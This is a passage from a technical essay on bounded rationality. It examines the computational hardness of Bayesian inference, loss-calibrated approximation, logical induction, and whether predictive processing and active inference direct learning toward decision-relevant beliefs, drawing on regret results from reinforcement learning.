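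A Bayesian network makes the probabilities easier to store. It is a diagram with arrows from each fact to the facts it directly influences. If no fact has more than three direct influences, each fact needs at most eight probabilities, one for each combination of those influences, so 400 numbers can describe all 50 facts. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, the size of the description is proportional to the number of facts in many interesting cases. But even with this compact description, the agent may still have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of combinations to find the probability that the berries are poisonous.

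### How hard is exact Bayesian reasoning?

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its cube, which is 125,000 for 50 facts. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as scheduling exams without clashes. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists.

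Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. To see why, suppose a logic puzzle has 50 facts that must satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". In the puzzle's network, a fair coin decides each fact, and a final node is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The probability that this node is true is zero if the puzzle has no solution and 2⁻⁵⁰ if it has exactly one. An agent that could always compute this probability quickly could also quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

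Approximate answers don't remove the difficulty if the agent wants a guarantee of their accuracy. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists approximate inference as NP-hard too, a result of Dagum and Luby (1993). Suppose a method always came within 0.4 of the correct posterior. The agent could set the final node to true and use the method to estimate the probability that the first fact is true. The estimate would be at most 0.4 if that fact is false in every solution, since the correct probability is then 0, and at least 0.6 if it is true in every solution. The agent could fix the first fact at its more probable value, do the same for the next one, and continue until it had solved the puzzle.

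Planning is harder still. An agent with two acts and two possible observations in each round has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories after thirty rounds, and each may leave it in a different belief state. If the agent always sees the state of the world, long-established methods can find the best policy quickly. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees the state only partly, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A fast method is even less likely to exist for PSPACE-complete problems than for NP-complete ones, which are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

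An agent can make planning easier by considering only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this restricted problem in a lower complexity class than PSPACE, but calculating the expected reward of even one small policy is still hard. When planning has no fixed end, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a good enough policy exists, according to a proof by Madani and colleagues (1999) cited in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*.

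These results all concern worst cases. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that exact inference can take less than exponential time on some kinds of network. For example, if the 50 facts fall into five unconnected groups of ten, the agent needs only 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 probabilities. Planning can be easy too. In the earlier choice between a safe option and an unknown one, only the numbers of successes and failures mattered, so a hundred tries lead to just 5,151 belief states.

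The puzzle that makes approximation hard also involves an observation with a probability of perhaps 2⁻⁵⁰. When the evidence is less surprising, the agent can simulate the network many times and count the outcomes in the runs that match what it saw. With 10,000 matching runs, the typical error is at most about 0.005. The hardness results therefore don't prove that brains reason badly in the situations they usually meet.

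These results don't favour predictive processing either, because describing a network's exact posterior as the minimum of free energy doesn't make it easier to find. Ignoring useless questions saves an agent work, but it may not remove the difficulty, because a useful question can be as hard as any other. The question in the logic puzzle is already about a single node, and that node could determine whether the berries are safe.

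### Learning first and deciding later

Exact Bayesian updating does not use utilities, so an agent with unlimited computing power can learn first and decide later. Two such agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite aims could share one posterior without loss to either.

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, showed that this separation can fail when the posterior is approximate. Suppose, for example, that under the forager's exact posterior the probability is 0.25 that the berries are poisonous and, independently, 0.95 that the bush is of the red variety. She can remember only one of these probabilities and will treat the other as 0.5. As before, eating is worth 10 if the berries are wholesome and −20 if they are poisonous. She could also plant a cutting, which is worth 10 if the bush is red and −20 if it isn't,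 because only the red variety grows in her soil.

| What she remembers | Divergence of exact posterior from her beliefs (bits) | Loss when deciding whether to eat | Loss when deciding whether to plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the variety | 0.19 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Only the poison | 0.71 | 0 | 8.5 |

To make her beliefs as accurate as possible overall, she should remember the variety, but then she walks away from berries that have an expected utility of 2.5. Remembering the poison lets her eat, although it makes her beliefs less accurate overall. If she wants to plant a cutting instead, she should remember the variety. Neither approximation is best for both decisions, so she has to consider what she will do to choose well between them.

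Bayes' rule and the expected-utility formula are still correct when computation is limited, but the argument that an agent can learn without regard to its decisions and lose nothing by it fails. That argument relies on an exact learner, which learns whatever is useful because it learns everything. A bounded learner may have to choose between learning as much as possible and learning what is useful.

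Lacoste-Julien and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which an operator must decide whether to shut down a nuclear power plant without knowing its temperature. The posterior has a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near the critical point, but the operator approximates it with a single bell curve. Suppose the peaks are at 300 and 500 degrees, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees each. A temperature above 480 degrees causes a meltdown, which has a loss of 1,000, and shutting down has a loss of 10.

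Under the exact posterior, the probability of a meltdown is about 0.049, so running the plant has an expected loss of 49 and the operator should shut it down. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the posterior puts the probability at about 0.00007, so the expected loss seems to be only 0.07. A curve that fits only the large peak, as the usual variational method tends to produce, gives an even lower probability. A third curve could describe the temperatures poorly but still lead to the right decision, as long as it put the probability of a meltdown above 0.01.

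Sampling has the same weakness. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, point out that a finite set of samples is also an approximation, even if infinitely many would be exact. An operator who drew twenty temperatures from the exact posterior would have a 37% chance of drawing none above 480. Loss-calibrated inference is meant to address this problem by making the approximation most accurate where errors would do the most harm.

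There is still a good argument for general accuracy. If no event's probability is off by more than δ, the agent's loss can't exceed 2δ times the range of its utilities. The forager's utilities for a meal span a range of 30, so with an error of at most 0.01 she would lose at most 0.6. The same limit applies to every decision with that range, which is valuable if she doesn't know what she will have to decide. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues accept that ignoring the decision is probably reasonable when the losses are unknown. But she can rely on this limit only if her method guarantees that accuracy, and Dagum and Luby's result implies that no fast method can do so for every network unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

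Aiming for general accuracy also favours one kind of decision over others. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that the divergence of the exact posterior from an approximation is the loss in a decision where the agent must announce a probability for every possible state and receives a penalty equal to the surprise of the true one. An agent that minimises this divergence is therefore preparing for a decision that depends on all its beliefs at once, which the forager rarely faces.

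### Evidence that takes work to use

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, also assumes that using the evidence takes no effort. But the agent has to work out a posterior and the best act for each possible result. If that effort outweighs the benefit of the evidence, the agent does better to ignore the evidence, even if it didn't have to look for it.

New evidence can also make the agent's other beliefs harder to manage. Before the forager falls ill, she can store separate probabilities that the berries, the mushrooms and the stream water are bad. Afterwards, these possibilities are no longer independent, because learning that the mushrooms were bad would make it less likely that the berries were too. With thirty possible causes, she could need a probability for each of about a billion combinations instead of just thirty probabilities. Good's theorem also requires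 that the agent expect to respond correctly to evidence, and a bounded agent may have good reason to doubt that it will.

### Small worlds and cluttered minds

Philosophers and statisticians knew about these problems long before predictive processing. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage argued that the proverb "look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would require a person to plan an entire life in advance, with an act for every situation that might arise. He thought this was ridiculous, since even planning a picnic that way is beyond human powers. People instead reason about **small worlds**, which treat many detailed states of the real world as the same.

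The forager's decision about eating has only two states, poisonous and wholesome. The wholesome state includes both berries that keep all winter and berries that rot within a week. That difference doesn't matter if she eats them at once, but it does if she wants to store them. A small world can therefore be adequate for one decision and not for another. To check whether it is adequate, she would have to compare it with the larger world she was trying to avoid considering. Savage could not give general rules for choosing small worlds and suspected that the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

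Good later distinguished two types of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. One with type II rationality takes that time and effort into account, so it may leave some beliefs rough or even inconsistent if correcting them isn't worth it. This gives Falkovich's observation a normative basis that doesn't depend on predictive processing. A mind that neglects the veins on a leaf in favour of the taste of a berry may be making the best use of its time. But working out whether a thought is worth having also takes thought, which is why later researchers tried to calculate the value of computation.

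In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman similarly advised people not to clutter their minds with trivialities. Someone who believes that it is raining could infer that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and then go on to infer endless other true but useless things. Harman thought that people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true. He also argued that they can't generally reason by updating probabilities, because preparing for any combination of thirty pieces of evidence would take about a billion probabilities.

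Harman's advice limits what people should store to what interests them, which is broader than what is useful for action, since people are interested in many things they can't act on. The advice has to shape the habits by which people form beliefs, because examining each possible belief to reject the trivial ones would itself fill the mind with trivialities.

### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

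Standard probability theory also requires an agent to be **logically omniscient**, which means knowing every consequence of what it believes. If A implies B, the agent must give B at least as high a probability as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from ordinary arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

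The forager would have to calculate that digit, because no observation would reveal it. Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who bets on a distant digit of π would have to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking required agents to respect an implication only once they know about it. Someone who hasn't yet proved that A implies B may therefore give A a higher probability than B without being irrational.

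Hacking also weakened the traditional argument for the laws of probability. According to this argument, an agent that breaks the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact can exploit any agent that doesn't, and it seems too strict to call every such agent irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues consider Hacking's approach similar in spirit to theirs but object that such relaxations don't determine what probabilities an agent should have before it finds a proof.

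### Logical induction

Their own answer is logical induction, which Demski considers a deeper theory of bounded rationality than predictive processing. He thinks predictive processing is closer to enthusiasm for particular approximation methods, while logical induction gives a principled account of what it means to reason well with limited resources.

The theory represents beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs every day, while traders look for mistakes in the prices. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that uses a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the Dutch book requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing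 power.

Two simple traders show how this criterion corrects beliefs. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements and their negations at 40 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and is certain to receive $1 eventually, without knowing what the statement means. Now suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells these shares will have to pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. If no trader can make unlimited profits, neither mistake can continue forever.

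Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. It combines the trades of more and more traders and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. They also proved that any logical inductor has several desirable properties:

- Its probabilities settle down over time and are logically consistent in the limit.
- It learns to recognise theorems that follow an easily computed pattern, often long before the theorem prover reaches them.
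- If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.
- It never becomes certain, even in the limit, of a statement that has no proof.

To see why the last property holds, suppose the price of a statement fell towards zero although no proof ruled the statement out. A trader could then buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1. The criterion doesn't allow such an opportunity, so the price can't approach zero.

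These results support Demski's view that a theory of bounded reasoning need not start from an exact posterior and then approximate it. But they are mostly about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal", and there is no computable limit on how long it takes to learn. They also show that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the forager's beliefs will be reasonable at any time before she dies.

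Logical induction also doesn't direct effort towards useful questions. A share pays the same dollar whether its statement is about poison or a distant digit of π, and traders profit from wrong prices whether or not any decision depends on them. Garrabrant and colleagues list the ability to concentrate on "decision-relevant claims" among the properties a good theory should have, and acknowledge that theirs lacks it. Someone who wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true would have no obvious way to make the algorithm spend its time on it.

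Demski complains that predictive processing reduces the error of all beliefs without picking out the useful ones. This complaint therefore also applies to the theory he prefers. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate algorithm could decide what to think about and use a logical inductor to find out which facts are related, but they call this idea "purely speculative".

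## Does predictive processing aim learning at what is useful?

Demski's complaint was that minimising free energy reduces the error of all beliefs, whether or not they are useful for action. The formula for variational free energy largely bears him out:

F = Σ q(s) × log₂ [q(s) / P(o, s)]

F depends on the agent's probabilities q, its model P and its observation o, and has no term for payoffs. If poisoning became ten times worse for the forager, F would stay the same for every set of beliefs she could hold.

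Minimising F would still give her priorities if she couldn't remember everything. In the earlier example, she might be able to remember only one probability, either that of poison or that of the red variety. Forgetting the probability of poison raises F by 0.21 bits, while forgetting that of the red variety raises it by 1.20 bits. To minimise F, she should remember the probability of the red variety, even if her only decision is whether to eat. Her priorities would therefore depend on the size of each error in bits, not on its consequences for her.

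If she changed the model P to reflect her payoffs, the result would be wishful thinking. Suppose she lowers her prior probability of poison from 0.2 to 0.05 because she would like the berries to be wholesome. After the bitter taste, her probability of poison is then 0.17 instead of 0.5. She eats because eating seems worth about 4.8, when it is really worth −5.

Active inference keeps them in a separate part. *Active inference and learning* starts from the premise that everything minimises variational free energy, including the choice of policy, so F has to cover the agent's beliefs about its own actions too. If u is the next action and the agent treats its beliefs about u and s as independent, the extended formula in nats is, up to a constant:

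F = Σ q(s) × ln [q(s) / P(o, s)] + Σ q(u) × [ln q(u) + G(u)]

Preferences affect the second sum through the expected free energy G, but the usual rules for revising beliefs about the world use only the first sum. If predictive processing directs learning towards what is useful, it must do so in some other way.

### Attention and precision

Predictive processing might aim learning at what is useful through attention, which it explains as precision weighting. A brain learns more from an error when it gives the error more weight, so precision weighting could in principle select the errors that matter for action.

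Precision measures reliability, however. Suppose a signal's errors are normally distributed, with an average squared size of v. If the agent's other beliefs stay fixed, the part of free energy that depends on the precision w is, in nats:

½ × (w × v − ln w)

Free energy is lowest when w = 1/v, whatever the signal is about. If the forager sees the veins on a leaf clearly but can barely taste the berry, minimising free energy gives more weight to the veins than to the taste.

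She could give the taste extra weight because it matters more to her, but precision also affects what she concludes. In the earlier example of the branch at dusk, her best estimate of the distance was 62 centimetres. If she needed the branch so badly that she treated the visual signal as more reliable than it was, her estimate could rise to 68 centimetres and she would be more likely to miss. Needing the branch is a good reason to step closer, but it doesn't make the blurred image more reliable.

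Stepping closer makes the signal more precise, but it is an action, and active inference chooses actions by their expected free energy, which includes preferences. Clark presents predictive processing as the latest step away from a passive view of perception. Research in the 1990s that had also moved away from this view already stressed searching for task-relevant information just in time to use it. That idea doesn't depend on predictive processing, and it assumes the brain can tell which information is relevant to its task.

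Defenders have also suggested that precision could let a brain switch between detailed models and quick shortcuts, depending on which best reduces the uncertainty that matters to the organism. Precision can measure how uncertain the brain is, but something else has to determine which uncertainty matters.

### What evolution can select

Falkovich's answer was evolution. He wrote that legs are a model of the ground they walk on and colour vision is a model of berries in a bush. On this view, an animal doesn't have to work out from scratch what is useful, because its body and brain already reflect what was useful to its ancestors.

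*I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* applies the same idea to bacteria. A bacterium's most basic priors concern the amount of energy and the chemical composition its body needs. Evolution set these priors, and the genome encodes them. When the body departs from them, the bacterium is in a surprising state, and its behaviour serves to get it out of that state.

Evolution can make learning selective. An animal without receptors for ultraviolet light won't waste memory on ultraviolet patterns. But this selectivity arises because some ancestors had more offspring than others, which doesn't require any individual to minimise free energy. A Bayesian can give the same explanation: evolution shaped the agent's senses, hypotheses and prior. Falkovich's reply therefore explains some of the selectivity without favouring either theory.

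It also can't explain what people learn about recent inventions. A commuter who knows which train door opens nearest the stairs didn't inherit that knowledge, or any special interest in train doors. She may have inherited a general tendency to notice what saves effort, but that doesn't explain how the tendency leads her to learn about the door and not the colour of the seats.

*The Problems with Prediction* raises a related difficulty by treating the dark room problem as several problems, including whether predictive processing can specify the surroundings that an organism acts to reach. The broadest versions of the theory, such as the free-energy principle, offer many ways to answer this, but they raise harder questions about how an organism would implement the answer. An appeal to evolution still needs a mechanism that works within the organism's lifetime.

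### Preferences that select the data

Preferences could direct learning toward what is useful by determining what an agent does and therefore what evidence it gets. A forager who looks for food sees many berries and few beetles. Even if she updates impartially on everything she sees, she will learn more about berries than about beetles.

An early simulation showed that an agent can act well with a very simple model. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, Baltieri and Buckley (2017) described an agent that moves towards light even though its model bears little resemblance to its environment. With some parameter settings, the agent behaved pathologically instead. Baltieri and Buckley gave the agent its model, so the simulation doesn't show how an agent could learn one.

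Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied the learning itself in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*. They point out that nothing in the environment marks which facts are relevant to behaviour. Their simulated agent resembles a bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step it observes whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient, then either runs one unit forward or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down.

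The agent can read the gradient but has to learn how its actions affect it. Its model has four parts, one for each combination of an action (running or tumbling) and the current gradient (positive or negative). Each part contains the probabilities that the next gradient will be positive or negative. These probabilities start at random values, and the agent updates them after every step.

Tschantz and colleagues compared four kinds of agent. One minimised expected free energy, one sought only the positive gradients it preferred, one sought only information gain about its model, and one acted at random. All four updated their beliefs by the same rule. To test what the agents had learned, the researchers placed each one 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning. In this test, every agent chose its actions by minimising expected free energy, so any difference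 in performance came from the models. The researchers averaged the results over 300 models for each kind of agent and each length of training.

| How the agent acted while learning | Transitions it mostly saw | Accuracy of its model | Models that failed after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Running up the gradient | Lower | 0% |
| Preferences only | Running up the gradient | Lowest | 36% |
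| Information gain only | An even spread | Highest | 0% |
| At random | An even spread | Highest | 0% |

The agent that minimised expected free energy needed the fewest steps to learn a model that took it close to the source, although its model was less accurate overall than those of the two agents without goals. A model was more accurate the less it diverged from one trained on unlimited data about every action in every gradient. The goal-directed agents learned less than the agents without goals about three of the four combinations of action and gradient. The agent that minimised expected free energy made up for this by learning much more than the others about running in a positive gradient, which matters most for reaching the source.

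The same pattern appeared in the agents' errors in predicting the results of their own actions. After 300 steps of learning, the agent driven only by preferences had the smallest errors. The information seeker had the largest, because it kept choosing actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. The researchers also checked which parameters they could remove from each model without making it a worse explanation of the data. They could remove the most from the model learned by minimising expected free energy.

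A model counted as a failure if the agent had not moved more than 50 units towards the source by the end of the test. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 4,000 didn't help the agents that followed only their preferences. According to one failed model, tumbling was more likely than running to lead to a positive gradient, even when the agent was already facing up the gradient. The agent therefore always tumbled and never saw the evidence that would have corrected the model. The pessimistic agent in the hundred-round example was stuck for the same reason.

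Information gain can free such an agent. The researchers gave a failed model to an agent that minimised expected free energy. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, by which time it had learned so much about tumbling that running offered more information. It then tried running, found that this kept it in a positive gradient, and kept running.

The models became selective only because the agents acted differently and so saw different transitions. Every agent revised its model by the same free-energy rule, which applies equally to transitions that help the agent reach the source and those that don't. The researchers confirmed this by reversing the preferences. The goal-directed agents then mostly ran down the gradient and learned more about moving in that direction, while the models of the other two agents didn't depend on their preferences.

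Demski therefore needs to qualify his claim, made eight months after this study, that he knew of no theory of predictive processing that improves on Bayesian theory by favouring useful beliefs. Active inference does favour them, through its choice of what to observe, but so does a Bayesian agent that plans over belief states. Tschantz and colleagues didn't include such an agent in their comparison. Their agents looked only one step ahead, and the agent guided only by preferences didn't consider what it might learn, like the naive planner that ignored the cue in the T-maze. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that any method of balancing exploration with exploitation could bring similar benefits.

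We learn less from the study about what an agent should represent. A complete description of the task would include the agent's position, its orientation and a map of the chemical. The agents represented only the sign of the gradient, which is much simpler, but the researchers chose this representation for them. The researchers also set the weight of preferences relative to information at one tenth to keep the two in the same range.

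Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that their agents act well partly *because* their models misrepresent the world. They mean the agent's prior belief that positive gradients are more probable, which is false until the agent acts on it. If we follow Junker and colleagues and treat such a prior as a desire, it isn't a misrepresentation. The agent does misrepresent tumbling, because it has spent more time learning about running, but nothing in the results suggests that these errors help.

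### Can information gain protect the best action?

Information gain kept every agent in this small task from failing. In an October 2026 preprint, *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok asked whether it does so in general. They compared active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from rewards.

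Bayes-UCBVI is an optimistic method. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, large enough to cover any likely underestimate. This leads the agent to retry actions that seem bad only because of early bad luck. Kandemir and Çelikok gave the Bayes-UCBVI and active inference agents the same beliefs about how the world changes. The version of active inference closest to Bayes-UCBVI differed from it only in what it added to the estimated values.

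Information gain shrinks too fast. Suppose an option succeeds half the time and the agent has tried it N times. The agent's estimate of the success rate will typically be wrong by about 0.5/√N, while the information it can expect from one more try is about 1/(2N) nats.

| Tries | Typical error | Information gain (nats) | Square root of information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
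| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0071 |

Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the error becomes ten times smaller and the information gain a hundred times smaller. If the agent sets its allowance by multiplying the information gain by a fixed number, the allowance will eventually be too small to cover the error, however large that number is.

Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.48 or try an option that succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1 for each success. Only 45 of its first 100 tries succeeded, so it estimates the success rate at 0.45. If a nat is worth one unit of reward, adding the information gain raises the option's score to only about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe reward. This teaches it nothing about the option, so the scores never change, and it loses an average of 0.02 a round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. If the agent had added the square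 root of the information gain instead, the score would have been 0.52, and it would have tried the option again.

Kandemir and Çelikok proved that this can happen to agents that always take the action with the highest score. For any fixed weight on information gain, there is a task with four states, two actions and two steps per episode in which the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of taking the best action only a limited number of times, however many episodes follow. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. To avoid this, the weight would have to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes, unless the agent starts with a very optimistic prior.

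Many active inference agents choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more probable. Such an agent keeps taking the best action some of the time, but it also keeps taking worse ones, so its regret also grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Demski had the same complaint about planning by conditioning on success.

A third problem is that the agent's information gain about the state of the world may not shrink as it learns. If the agent can see the state clearly, this gain equals the unpredictability of the next state, so an action with random results stays attractive even if the agent knows their exact probabilities. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that the agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for this reason, even when it knows both how the world changes and what the rewards are. The irrelevant coin tosses posed the same problem for an agent with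 unlimited computation.

They repaired active inference by dropping this last term and using the square root of the information gain about how the world changes. They also multiplied it by the range of the values at stake, because a belief that affects a payoff of 100 needs a larger allowance than one that affects a payoff of 1. The repair thus converts nats into units of payoff, which information gain alone does not do. The regret of this calibrated agent grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

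Even so, calibration gave the agent no advantage over Bayes-UCBVI when the rewards were fixed. The calibrated agent's guarantee is weaker by a factor that depends on how many states can follow an action. The calibrated agent has to allow for errors in the probabilities of all those states, while Bayes-UCBVI only has to allow for errors that change the action's value.

These results need some caution because they are so new that other researchers have had almost no time to check them. Kandemir and Çelikok checked them repeatedly, and they disclose that they used AI systems throughout the work. The AI systems found the counterexamples behind the lower limits on regret, after long exchanges with the two researchers. The mismatch between 1/N and 1/√N is much easier to verify than the full theorems, and it alone shows why a fixed weight is risky.

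### A more favourable theorem

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an agent that minimises expected free energy can both learn the truth and keep its regret low. Their agent chooses one query x at a time, such as where to place a sensor, to maximise:

β × (information gain from x) − (expected penalty from x)

The number β is the weight on information, which they call curiosity. Their main condition is that it must be large enough at every step:

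β ≥ min over x of [ (expected penalty from x) / (information gain from x) ]

This means that, for at least one query, the information has to be worth the penalty. The weight on information can change from step to step, which largely explains the different conclusions. In the example with the safe reward, the agent expected to lose about 0.03 and gain 0.005 nats by trying the other option again, so information needed a weight of about 6, but the agent gave it a weight of 1. More generally, an information gain of 1/(2N) needs a weight of √N to offset a typical error of 0.5/√N. Kandemir and Çelikok likewise found that the weight must grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Li and colleagues assume that the agent has enough curiosity, and the negative theorem shows that no fixed amount is enough for every task.

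Their upper limit on total regret over T queries has three parts. The first is the largest weight used, multiplied by the most information that T queries could provide. The second grows with the square root of T times that information. The third adds up the differences between the true penalties and the agent's estimates of them. Average regret falls towards zero only if all three parts grow more slowly than T. If the weight has to grow with the square root of T, the first part can still grow more slowly than T if the available information grows slowly enough.

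The third part matters in the safe-reward example because the agent believes that the safe reward is the best it can get, so it estimates its loss at zero when the true loss is 0.02 a round. That difference alone adds 200 to the limit over 10,000 rounds. The theorem still holds for this agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's regret will level off. The theorem about learning the truth has a similar exception. It requires queries that distinguish the true hypothesis from the others, and an agent that always takes the safe reward makes none.

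The tasks differ as well. Li and colleagues prove their regret limit for choosing inputs to an unknown smooth function. Each result also gives information about nearby inputs, so an agent may still learn about an input it has stopped choosing. In Kandemir and Çelikok's tasks, actions change the state and the agent learns about each state and action separately, so once it stops taking an action in a particular state, it learns nothing more about that action there.

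In their experiments, Li and colleagues did use fixed weights. They compared weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6 on a simple function and found that smaller weights led to less regret, as long as they were sufficient. They also simulated sensors that track a chemical plume and become useless when the concentration is too high. The less informative the measurements were about the plume, the larger the weight had to be, but too large a weight made the estimates worse. In a power-grid problem with 40 inputs, a larger weight than necessary led to more regret before the regret levelled off.

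Each result is an average over five runs. If a fixed weight failed in one run out of 24, five runs would contain no failure 81% of the time, so the experiments don't conflict with the negative theorem. The experiments also support only some of Li and colleagues' practical advice. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident. By their own condition, this is safe only if the expected penalty shrinks at least as fast as the information gain.

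### Goals chosen after the data

Information gain has an advantage when an agent doesn't know in advance what it will want. Suppose an agent has estimated the success rates of 100 unrelated options, each with a margin of error that is large enough 99% of the time. If the agent always intended to use one particular option, there is only a 1% chance that it has underestimated that option by more than the margin. But suppose someone who knows the true rates sees the estimates and picks a goal that requires an option the agent has underestimated by more than the margin. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 options meets that condition.

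Bayes-UCBVI is vulnerable to this because its allowance is designed for one set of rewards at a time. Kandemir and Çelikok constructed a case in which an opponent picks each goal after seeing the agent's data. In that case, Bayes-UCBVI's regret grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The regret of the calibrated active inference agent, starting from a uniform prior, still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, because its allowance covers errors about how the world changes, whatever the rewards turn out to be.

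The same difficulty can arise without an opponent, when an agent sets its own goals. For example, a body might adjust its preferred temperature or weight to what it has recently experienced. The goal then depends on the same data as the agent's estimates, so an error in the data can affect both.

This is the best case for learning more than current goals require, but it has limits. Older reinforcement learning methods also make allowances that don't depend on the rewards, so active inference has an advantage over methods like Bayes-UCBVI but not over all alternatives. The agents being compared also differ in their priors as well as their allowances. Flexibility can also increase regret. In the hardest tasks that Kandemir and Çelikok consider, with S states, an agent that doesn't learn from its past goals has about √S times as much regret as it would with a fixed goal. For 10,000 states, that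 is a factor of 100. An agent that treats past goals as evidence about the world could reduce the factor to about 10, because an opponent who knows how the world works reveals something about it by choosing a goal. Active inference can't do this because it takes preferences as given and doesn't learn from them.

### Choosing what to represent

So far the agents have learned about a fixed set of states. A bounded agent also needs a state abstraction, which treats several detailed states as one, as Savage's small worlds do. If active inference could find such groupings by itself, it would come close to what Falkovich claimed.

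Kandemir and Çelikok studied agents that choose an abstraction from a list of candidates while they act. The active inference agent judges each candidate by how well it predicts the agent's raw observations. This is a sound way to find the correct abstraction if the data are good, but the agent's curiosity can spoil the data. The agent is also curious about which raw observations each abstract state produces, so it may prefer a worse action just because that action leads to many different observations.

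The forager might have to choose between a path to a berry bush and a path to a beach where no two pebbles look the same. She learns more about what pebbles look like from each one she sees, so she keeps going to the beach. In the task that Kandemir and Çelikok constructed, the agent does the same whenever the number of possible observations is at least two more than twice the number of episodes. For 1,000 episodes, that means 2,002 different observations, and a camera could easily produce more. The agent makes this mistake even if it already knows which observations belong together, how the abstract states change and what rewards they give, so nothing it learns at the beach can improve its choices.

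One could leave out the raw observations and judge each abstraction by how well it predicts its own categories, roughly as some recent machine-learning systems do. But an abstraction can become easy to predict by leaving out information. An agent that puts everything into a single category will always predict the next category correctly. Kandemir and Çelikok showed that an abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can score higher than the correct one. An agent that acts on the merged abstraction gets no data that would reveal the mistake, and its regret again grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

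Their third agent judges abstractions by value, using GOLF, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect after each action in each state. If it is correct, the value before a step equals the expected reward for that step plus the expected value afterwards. GOLF rejects value functions that violate this rule too badly on the agent's data, and the agent acts on the most optimistic of those that remain.

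An abstraction limits which value functions the agent can use. If the forager puts poisonous and wholesome berries in the same category, she has to assign the same value to eating either kind. Once she has eaten both kinds, her data will count against that abstraction. An abstraction that ignores the veins on the leaves doesn't have this problem, because the veins make no difference to the value of anything she does. Judging abstractions by value therefore preserves the distinctions that matter for her actions.

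The regret of this agent grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes that the correct abstraction is on the list, that rewards depend only on the abstract state and the action, and that every episode starts in the same state. The proof bounds the reward the agent loses while learning, but not the computation it needs to compare all the candidates. Within these limits, GOLF maps the world by what it can do there, as Falkovich wanted a mind to do, because its learning objective includes the value of actions, which variational free energy leaves out.

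## How can approximate Bayesian learning be aimed at decisions?

Demski said in the thread that practical Bayesian inference has tools for focusing on the most useful parts of a problem. One is loss-calibrated inference, and a small version of the power-plant example shows what it has to do.

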